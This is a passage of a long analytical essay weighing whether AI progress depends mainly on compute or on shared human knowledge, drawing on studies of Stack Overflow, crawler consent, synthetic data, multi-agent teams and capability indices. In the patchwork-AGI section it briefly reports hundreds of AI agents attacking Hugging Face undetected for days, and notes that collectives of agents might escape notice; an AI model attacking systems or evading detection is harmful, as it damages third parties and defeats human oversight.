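If data depends on participation, developers should also worry about whether people keep contributing. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT made programmers post less. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the site had been shrinking for years, so measuring ChatGPT's effect required an estimate of how many posts there would have been without it.

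They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were forums for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was still bad at. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all five sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months relative to the other four sites. The true effect may have been larger, since some users of the comparison sites probably turned to ChatGPT too.

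PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the number of new questions since then:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received only 969 questions in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*). The monthly counts change somewhat depending on when someone runs the query, partly because the database leaves out deleted questions, but the downward trend is clear.

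Hostile moderators are another possible cause besides ChatGPT, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users blame them. Their hostility may well explain much of the slow decline before 2022, when questions fell by about 8% a year. It explains the 57% annual drop between 2022 and 2025 much less well, unless moderators suddenly became far more hostile. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's own surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

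The kind of question also changed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change at first in how users rated posts, and beginners and experts cut back on posting by similar amounts. But Han and colleagues found that, over three years, easy questions disappeared fastest, especially on subjects that the site already covered well. The share of Python questions that were basic fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share that were advanced rose from 15% to 54%. Total volume across 30 programming languages, however, was about 80% below its earlier trend. If Python questions fell by that much, the number of advanced ones still dropped by more than a quarter.

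Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's head of community, who objects that such reports "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". That is a fair point about the archive, which anyone can still read. But the archive contains little about software released since 2025, and Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can learn enough about new software from documentation and code alone.

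Programmers still ask questions, but now they ask a chatbot, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that these conversations belong to the company that runs it. People may therefore contribute as much as before, but to one laboratory instead of everyone. This would give the laboratory with the most users an advantage that its competitors can't get from the public web. Something similar may be happening to shared code. *Coding Alone?* finds that developers' output on GitHub, a site for hosting code, has become less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and comments.

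The decline could partly correct itself. If models are bad at helping with a new programming tool, its users have a reason to ask each other in public again, and the answers can help train the next model. This may be why questions on rare subjects have held up better. But the correction only works if enough experts are still on the site to answer.

### Websites that withdraw consent

Publishers can also refuse to let AI companies use their existing content. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets. It used archived copies from 2016 to April 2024 to track each site's robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of the site web crawlers (programs that download pages) may access.

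In mid-2023, sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation's crawler held about 1% of the text in the three datasets. By April 2024 they held 5% to 7%. Among the largest and most important sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The share rose most among news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%.

These figures overstate how much text any one company lost. In the most important part of one dataset, 26% of the text came from sites that barred OpenAI, but only 13% from sites that barred Anthropic and 4% from sites that barred Meta. Robots.txt files aren't legally binding. Terms of service may be, and 45% of the same dataset was covered by terms that restricted crawling. But Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore such terms.

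If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing a third of all text would make developers run out less than six months sooner. The loss matters more to developers that need particular kinds of text. A laboratory that obeys every robots.txt file can still train on plenty of shop listings and company websites, but it loses access to much of the recent news and discussion.

Some sites have since started charging for access. PPC Land reports that Reddit, a large discussion site, earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, and that it has sued Anthropic for allegedly training on its content without permission. Paid licences fit the resource-threshold account quite well, because a developer with enough money can buy the text. But the money goes to the site's owner and doesn't necessarily give the people who write there a reason to continue.

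### Paying experts to teach models

AI companies also pay people to produce training data that the web lacks. A doctor might write a difficult case with a good answer, or grade several of a model's answers. Other experts build environments for reinforcement learning, each with a simulated workplace, a task and a program that scores the result.

Companies' spending on outside data rose to billions of dollars a year over roughly the two years to 2026, according to Transformer. That is much less than the tens of billions they spend on compute. But they also use their own staff and chips to produce data. By some guesses, this takes around 20% of their compute, which would be worth billions more for each company.

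Money doesn't remove every limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments where models learn to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. He told Transformer that there are only so many top experts in these attacks to hire, and that building environments too quickly just produces "slop".

This work is the hardest part of data to assign to either account. Capital pays for it, as it pays for chips, but outside experts have to keep contributing their knowledge, which is what participation means. The two accounts differ over what happens when spending rises. If twice the money buys twice the useful expertise, data is a resource like any other. McIntyre's experience suggests that in some fields it buys less than that, because the number of people who know the subject grows slowly.

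Expertise that a company buys also stays private. Laboratory A can pay a thousand surgeons for examples that Laboratory B never sees, though B might recover part of what A's model learned through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of A's.

### Training on a model's own output

The cheapest way to produce more text is to generate it with a model. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year, roughly half as many as the ten million typists would. If that text were as useful for training as human writing, running out of data would not be a concern.

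Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed what can go wrong. Suppose a model learns from some documents, writes M new ones, and the next model learns only from those. A subject that makes up a fraction q of the documents will be missing from the new set with probability

(1 − q)^M

If the subject makes up one document in a thousand and the model writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them covers it is about 37%. Later models can't bring the subject back, because they have never seen it. By the tenth generation, the chance that the subject has disappeared is about 84%, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues call the general process model collapse. Rare things vanish first, and eventually the output barely resembles the original data.

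They also tested this on a language model with 125 million weights. They trained the model further on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting the real text, and later ones wrote things that the first would never have produced. But when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

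*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that nobody has to discard the original data, and finds that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it. But avoiding collapse doesn't make the synthetic text useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which a model trained on such a mixture performed worse than one trained only on real data.

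*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also cites another remedy, adding new real data in every generation, which requires people who are still writing. But a laboratory can prevent collapse just by keeping a copy of the old data, so model collapse is a weaker argument for continued participation than it first appears. New human text is still necessary because old text doesn't cover what has changed since it was written.

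### Learning from experience

Synthetic data is far more valuable when there is a way to tell good output from bad, which these experiments leave out. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without human games, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. It started with the rules and an untrained network. Before each move, it used the network to search through possible continuations. After each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had ranked highly and the final result. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better games to learn from.

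Transformer notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero used this compute to generate its own training data, and the rules of chess ensured that the data was worth learning from.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want to extend this approach. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the most valuable human data is running out and that imitating people can't take AI much beyond human ability. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate instead of from a grader's opinion of its advice.

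bturtel, who posted a similar argument on the forum LessWrong, thinks a system must be able to explore and to find out whether its discoveries work. But the post distinguishes between human-level AI, which might be possible by teaching a model everything people know, and superintelligence, which would also have to learn things that nobody knows. A commenter replied that existing data must contain many patterns that no one has noticed, and that accurate simulations could replace some experiments. If so, a model could go somewhat beyond human knowledge before it needed any new data.

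Silver and Sutton's programme would also reduce the need for people's writing much more than the need for their participation. People would still have to let agents act and observe the results. For example, an agent can only learn whether its fitness advice works if someone follows it.

### Mathematics and chip-making

Mathematics is the best case for the view that a laboratory can produce its own data. A model can write many problems and attempted proofs, and a program can check each proof step by step. The laboratory keeps the proofs that pass and trains the next model on them. Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

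That is a thousand new proofs for every human one, so most of the proofs came from compute. But AlphaProof still needed the human proofs, as well as a checking language and a library of definitions that mathematicians had built together over many years. It isn't clear, though, that people have to keep contributing. In early 2023, ChatGPT was so bad at mathematics that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could use mathematics forums as a comparison group. Three years later, OpenAI was releasing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. But a proof checker doesn't measure how interesting a theorem is, so mathematicians may still have a role in choosing the questions.

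In chip-making, by contrast, much of what the staff of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, know about running a factory is not written down. No program can check whether a new way of adjusting a machine is a good idea, and trying it takes time and expensive materials. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discussed with Transformer what it would take to train a model on this knowledge. Even if every employee wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered the model's questions, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of recording.

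Companies have already begun collecting similar data for simpler work. Han and colleagues describe how Instawork, a platform for temporary jobs, pairs companies with people who wear head cameras while they cook, clean or water plants, so that robots can learn from the footage. Companies can evidently pay to turn some unwritten skills into a stock of data, but it is much less clear that video captures what an experienced engineer notices and why.

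The supply of compute depends on people whose knowledge is hard to record, which complicates the expectation that compute will be sufficient.

### Whether a shortage of data would slow self-improving AI

Reed disagrees with the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves to far beyond human level within a year of becoming able to do AI research. He argues that much of the data for teaching research skills doesn't exist, because some of the knowledge is only in people's heads and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Producing the data would take months or years, however clever the AI is. He expects these delays together to add several years to the process.

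Tom Davidson, whose compute-centric model predicted faster progress than Cotra's, thinks AI can get around this by learning more from less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more driving data, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Davidson expects automated researchers to discover a more efficient method quickly by working on digital tasks, where feedback is fast and cheap. The same method could then learn other skills from a small amount of real-world data. Where data is still missing, he expects companies to pay for it, since "the market economy will find a way".

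The comparison with the teenager is a little misleading because the teenager's 20 hours come after more than 15 years of watching how objects and people move, often from the passenger seat. Even that total is small compared with what current models need, so Davidson is right that they have a lot of room for improvement.

Reed's better reply is that efficient learning can't help with data that doesn't exist. If nobody knows whether a new research method works until a six-month experiment is over, even a perfect learner has to wait six months. A more efficient learner would need fewer demonstrations of skills that people already have, so Davidson's argument works better for those skills than for discoveries that depend on slow experiments.

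They also disagree about whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would work in the physical world. Dwarkesh Patel suspects that models will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Laboratories can't easily generate these demonstrations, because current models can't simulate messy workplaces well enough. Researchers could test how well such a method transfers by training a model only on digital tasks and then measuring how many hours of real demonstrations it needs to learn an unfamiliar trade. If that number falls quickly from one model to the next, a few willing experts in each trade may be able to provide enough demonstrations, but if it hardly changes, the pace of progress will depend for years partly on the people who have the skills.

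## Exchange of knowledge among AI systems

Several models with different skills might together do a job that no single model could do alone. Some researchers think general ability could arise this way, in a network of models, tools and people, before any one model has it. In this version of the knowledge-exchange account, AI systems exchange much of the knowledge themselves.

### General ability in a network

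In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as a system that can do any task that people routinely do. They call a group of agents a patchwork AGI if it meets this standard together although none of its members meets it alone. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A plans the work, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and D writes code to analyse the trends. A then summarises the results.

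The main argument is economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This gives developers a reason to build specialized agents. Once many of these exist, standards that let them find and use each other's skills may contribute as much to general ability as improving the agents themselves. Two such standards, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, already exist. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if connecting them becomes almost free.

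Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could develop gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces much better software for assigning tasks. The sudden version combines exchange with a threshold, a position few authors hold. It might also go unnoticed, because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, in many fields, that none of their members can solve. The worry is plausible, since OpenAI took days to notice suspicious activity when hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

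The network could also include people. Including them could make the idea trivial, because people with AI tools can already do whatever people can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count a mixed network as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work while people do narrow or physical jobs.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) make a similar claim but argue from biology. They see the major transitions in life on Earth, from multicellular organisms to human culture, as highly social, and expect the next intelligence explosion to be social too. AGI may then arrive through societies of agents "whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". Like the earlier essay two of them wrote with Evans, this is an argument from analogy.

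Genewein and colleagues also discuss large collectives of agents, but as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Their collectives come after AGI, so this route doesn't support the claim that a network will reach AGI first. The route also depends heavily on compute. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers could run ten billion AI instances in ten years for every one they can run today.

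The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* objects that there are hardly any specialist AI models to combine. The same frontier models are best at almost every task, so AI models are easy to rank from worst to best overall. A surgeon and a lawyer gain from working together because each knows things the other doesn't, but the best model gains much less from consulting a worse one.

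This objection works well against the economic argument. The low cost of specialists explains why a business might use many agents, but not why those agents could do something the best model can't. In the financial example, the agents differ mostly in their tools, and one agent could have all of those tools. However, an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its working memory, so a team of identical agents may be able to do a job that requires reading more documents than one agent can handle.

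*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that models can't reach general intelligence without coordination, and proposes a test. On a benchmark of causal reasoning, frontier models score at least 96% on a safety measure for questions about observed patterns, but only 20% to 75% for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that scaling and reinforcement learning alone won't bring this gap below 10 points, but that adding software to check and record a model's work, without changing the model, would close most of it. A single company could write that software, so even if the prediction came true, it wouldn't show that companies have to share knowledge.

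People who hope that intelligence will emerge from a network often cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. TechRadar's *Where generations of data scientists have failed, Moltbook might succeed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the IT company NTT DATA, describes millions of agents with different instructions, memories and tools. If one of them finds a better way to solve a problem, the others can copy it. This is the collective brain hypothesis applied to software, but the article doesn't measure anything that Moltbook's agents have achieved together. The agents' ability to exchange messages doesn't show that the exchange makes them more capable.

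### Debate inside a single model

Discussion might improve reasoning even if no participant has special knowledge, because people who disagree check each other's claims. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for similar discussion in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science, to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model.

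Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four signs of conversation in each text: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives, and a reconciliation. After adjusting for R1's longer output, questions with answers appeared in its reasoning about 35 percentage points more often than in V3's, changes of perspective 21 points more often, and reconciliations 19 points more often. Gemini also divided each text into separate voices, but only approximately. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it assigned 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

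To test whether conversation improves the answers, Kim, Lai and colleagues studied a smaller model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to be active in a particular kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and adjusted it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature and fell to 23.8% when they pushed it in the opposite direction.

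This is a large effect, but it may have little to do with conversation. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results almost six more times per problem, and someone working alone can say "oh" on noticing a mistake. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features gave accuracy only about 4 points higher than strengthening random features unrelated to conversation, so most of the improvement seems to come from something particular to surprise.

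Researchers also trained a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more common in its reasoning although nothing directly rewarded them. In another experiment, some models first learned to imitate dialogues about the problems and others to imitate monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on dialogues reached 38% accuracy and those trained on monologues 28%. With a different base model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But the original model, which had imitated neither, eventually caught up with the one that had imitated dialogues, so at least in that case the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

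Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether this is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. For the knowledge-exchange account, it matters more that all the voices come from the same weights. One voice can correct another's error, but it can't contribute a fact that isn't already in the model. The dialogue also developed through reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, which any laboratory with enough compute can do by itself. A model can apparently get some of the benefits of discussion without a partner, which makes outsiders less necessary.

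### When a team does better than one agent

The more direct test is to compare a team of agents with a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They kept the tools and instructions the same and organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator that assigned work and checked results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated one another, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

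| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Working in a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
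| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Working in a team lowered agents' performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of team, but performance improved by 81% in financial analysis and fell by 70% in crafting. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Crafting a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and finishing the object, in that order. The teams split this short job among several agents, which then spent much of their effort telling each other things that any one of them could have looked up.

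Independent teams came last on five of the six tasks. They had no vote, coordinator or discussion, so they had no way to separate good work from bad. The experiments on human groups also suggest that a larger group helps mainly when its members can find and use its best work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A better agent leaves fewer mistakes to correct, while coordination takes as much work as before. The table supports this only loosely, because some teams helped with office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. After accounting for having only six sets of tasks, the researchers described the interaction between team size and single-agent success as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect. If the rule holds, better models will keep making teams unnecessary for jobs that currently need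 them, though people will presumably also give agents harder jobs.

The study offers little support for the idea that more diversity would make teams of AI models perform better. In 13 tests on the website task, Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models, sometimes from different companies. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams of only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams did 2 points better, largely because of their stronger members. This counts against the theory behind Moltbook, but 13 tests on one task can't rule out gains from agents with truly different training or knowledge.

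### Whether teams win by using more compute

When a team of models outperforms a single model, the reason may be that the team uses more compute. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If five copies answer independently and the majority decides, the result is correct about 84% of the time. The copies have exchanged no knowledge, and the improvement comes from using five times as much compute. The improvement is smaller if the copies tend to make the same mistake.

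Teams of agents can use far more tokens than a single agent, which is a serious problem for many comparisons between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that agents consume 15 times more tokens. They also cite research by Smit and colleagues, in which debates between agents did not reliably beat methods such as asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer.

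A fair test would give the team and the single agent the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues say they did this, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also say that the teams' overhead amounted to between 1.6 and 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, and their results for efficiency don't fit equal budgets either:

| Organisation | Success rate | Turns per attempt | Successes per token, compared with one agent |
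|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100% |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63% |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35% |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32% |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20% |

Decentralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only 35% as many successes per token, so they must have used almost three times as many tokens. The equal budget may have covered each agent's reasoning but not the messages between agents.

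The losses in crafting and software are convincing because the teams did worse despite having at least as much compute. The large gain in financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent with three times the token budget might have closed part of the gap.

A defender of exchange could reply that extra compute helps only if it can be used well. A single agent that has filled its working memory can't do much with another million tokens, while a team can divide them among several memories. Coordination and compute would then be complements, so a laboratory would need both.

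But a team can use only so much compute well. In the tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, the number of turns grew roughly in proportion to n^1.7, where n is the number of agents, so going from three agents to ten would take almost seven times as many turns. In Henrich's formula, the improvement per generation grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so going from three learners to ten adds only 1.2β. If AI teams have similar returns, they will soon reach a size at which another agent uses more compute than its contribution is worth.

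Experiments with larger teams fit this expectation. Teams based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams based on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in teams building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing. The societies that Bratton and colleagues have in mind are much larger than eight agents.

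### A threshold in coordination

Better coordination could raise these limits, and economists have begun to ask what would happen if it did. In November 2026, Alex Imas, who studies the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, announced *The Economics of Intelligence*, written with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg. They ask why AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy has hardly changed. Part of their answer is that the economy consists of competing organisations, so a lone agent's ability is the wrong thing to look at.

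Their model has two effect thresholds, one in competence (individual skills such as coding and mathematics) and one in coordination (how well agents work together). AI can become "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, and they call the combination artificial superintelligence. They argue that the most visible changes may come from better coordination, which most benchmarks don't measure. They also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

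Imas and his co-authors build their argument about coordination on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist. He answered that buying everything on the market has costs, such as finding suppliers and negotiating contracts, but so does managing people inside a firm. A firm grows until organising one more activity internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else. Imas and his co-authors think AI could let firms grow past this limit if agents coordinate well enough.

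A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each agent adds 100 units of value to a firm, and coordinating n agents costs 10 × n^a units in total. It pays to add agents until coordinating one more costs 100 units, which happens at

n = (10/a)^(1/(a − 1))

The tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest a starting value of about 1.7 for *a*, if costs grow as fast as the number of turns.

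| Cost exponent a | Most profitable number of agents |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 44 |
| 1.3 | 900 |
| 1.2 | 40,000 |
| 1.1 | 3.9 billion |
| 1.0 | No limit |

The firm adds a few dozen agents when a falls from 1.7 to 1.5, but grows from the size of a large company to about half the world's population when a falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Steady progress in coordination could therefore have modest effects for years and then enormous ones.

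However, the calculation assumes that the thousandth agent adds as much value as the first. That is plausible for a firm that answers millions of separate customer enquiries, but not for one trying to solve a single research problem. If the total value were 1,000 × ln *n*, in line with Henrich's formula, the best size would rise only from 11 agents to 100 as *a* fell from 1.7 to 1.0, and there would be no threshold. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the work divides, as it did in the comparison between financial analysis and crafting.

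There are reasons to expect coordination to improve. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents can communicate much faster than people and that a coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Agents currently exchange written messages, which omit some of what each agent has worked out. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that models might avoid this loss by sharing their internal activity directly. Better rules might also help. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, gain or lose money depending on what they contribute, and gradually specialise.

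If coordination does become that easy, it won't necessarily favour openness. Coase's reasoning applies to knowledge as well as to goods, so a firm that can organise a million agents has less reason to buy expertise from others or to share its own. Laboratory A could then benefit enormously from knowledge exchange while nearly all of it took place inside its own data centres.

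## What each account predicts and which tests would separate them

From the outside, a laboratory whose agents exchange knowledge only with one another would look much like one with more chips. To tell the two accounts apart, we need cases where their predictions differ. The table states a fairly pure version of each account.

| Question | Resource-threshold account | Knowledge-exchange account | Do they differ? |
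|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | Whoever has the most compute | Whoever learns most from others, given enough chips to use it | Yes |
| How long does a lead last? | Until a competitor spends as much | Until the knowledge spreads | Yes |
| What does a cut in spending do? | Stops most progress until spending recovers | Slows progress a little | Yes |
| What does a cut in sharing do? | Costs money, as laboratories repeat each other's work | Slows everyone, including the leader | Yes |
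| Which fields does AI master last? | Those that take the most compute, such as very long tasks | Those where knowledge is unwritten, scattered and hard to check | Partly |
| Does ability jump? | Perhaps, when a much larger run passes the necessary amount | No, unless coordination suddenly improves | Partly |
| What happens while spending and sharing both grow? | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | No |
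| What happens to a laboratory with few chips and no access to others' work? | It falls behind | It falls behind | No |

Running a chip factory takes long chains of decisions and a lot of unwritten knowledge, so both accounts predict that AI will master it late. Supporters of the resource-threshold account also don't have to predict a jump in ability.

American companies lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they have both the most chips and many of the most knowledgeable people, so their lead fits either account. The length of leads is a little more informative. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, and no model since has led for as long. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted about three and a half months on Epoch AI's scores. Leads would get shorter if knowledge spread faster, but also if several companies had similar budgets or everyone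 released models more often.

### Why the historical record fits both accounts

Suppose that ability depends on compute and on shared ideas as follows:

ability = a × ln(compute) + b × ln(ideas)

The weights a and b are what we want to know. Compute grows fivefold every year, ideas grow threefold, and ability rises by one unit. Each year therefore adds ln 5, or 1.61, to the first logarithm and ln 3, or 1.10, to the second, which gives

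1.61a + 1.10b = 1

A weight of 0.62 on compute and nothing on ideas solves this equation. So does a weight of 0.91 on ideas and nothing on compute, or any mixture between them, such as 0.31 on compute and 0.46 on ideas. Ten more years of data wouldn't help, because every year gives the same equation again. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. The solutions differ only once one of the inputs changes course:

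| Weights | Yearly gain if nothing changes | If compute stops growing | If ideas grow only 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half and half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Ideas only | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |

Real inputs don't grow quite so evenly, but small variations aren't enough to tell the accounts apart. If compute grew sixfold in one year instead of fivefold, the compute-only weights would predict a gain of 1.11 units and the ideas-only weights a gain of 1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a year of progress is now about 14 points, that is a difference of 1.6 points, while the 90% confidence interval for a recent frontier model extends about 3 points in each direction.

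Ho and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing Llama models of different sizes. On their scale, the frontier improves by about 0.6 units a year. Their average estimate of the benefit of compute implies that fivefold growth in compute contributes 0.27 of those units, or 45%. Estimates from single Llama families range from 32% to 54%. So compute and methods probably both matter a great deal.

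But separating compute from methods doesn't show whether progress depends on resources or exchange. A better method produces the same benchmark scores whether it came from a public paper or from a secret experiment that cost millions of dollars. Finding better methods also takes compute, so if compute stopped growing, methods would probably improve more slowly too. The ideas-only row in the table therefore overstates progress in that case.

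### What the Epoch Capabilities Index shows

Changes in an index's growth can be informative even though, as Epoch AI acknowledges, its individual values are abstract. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and the best fit has the lines meeting on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year until then and by 15.5 points per year afterwards. The date is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the growth rate may have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1.

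Epoch AI later used scores available on 1 September 2026 to fit separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the best other models by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher, or roughly nine months of progress at the other models' rate. The earlier analysis required its lines to meet, so a jump in September would have moved the meeting point to an earlier date. This may be why it put the change in April, five months before any reasoning model came out.

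It is less clear whether there really was a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

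If ability depended only on the logarithm of training compute, the 1.85-fold acceleration in scores would mean that compute growth had risen from fivefold to about 20-fold a year. Estimates for the period are far lower, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Growth in training compute therefore can't explain the acceleration by itself. If ability depended only on methods, their improvement would have risen from threefold to 7.7-fold a year. Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress are close to that, but they use much the same benchmark scores, so they aren't independent confirmation.

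The exchange of knowledge may not have caused the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers used more compute to answer questions, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had their models write out reasoning. The extra compute is a resource, written reasoning is a method, and reinforcement learning at scale takes both a good method and many chips. The leading laboratories were also publishing less than before, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if more sharing had caused the acceleration.

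The acceleration was also concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This fits the expectation that AI will be slowest to master fields where knowledge is hard to check. But laboratories deliberately worked on mathematics and programming, so we can't tell how fast other fields would have improved with the same effort.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an investigation with access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed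 most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this cause.

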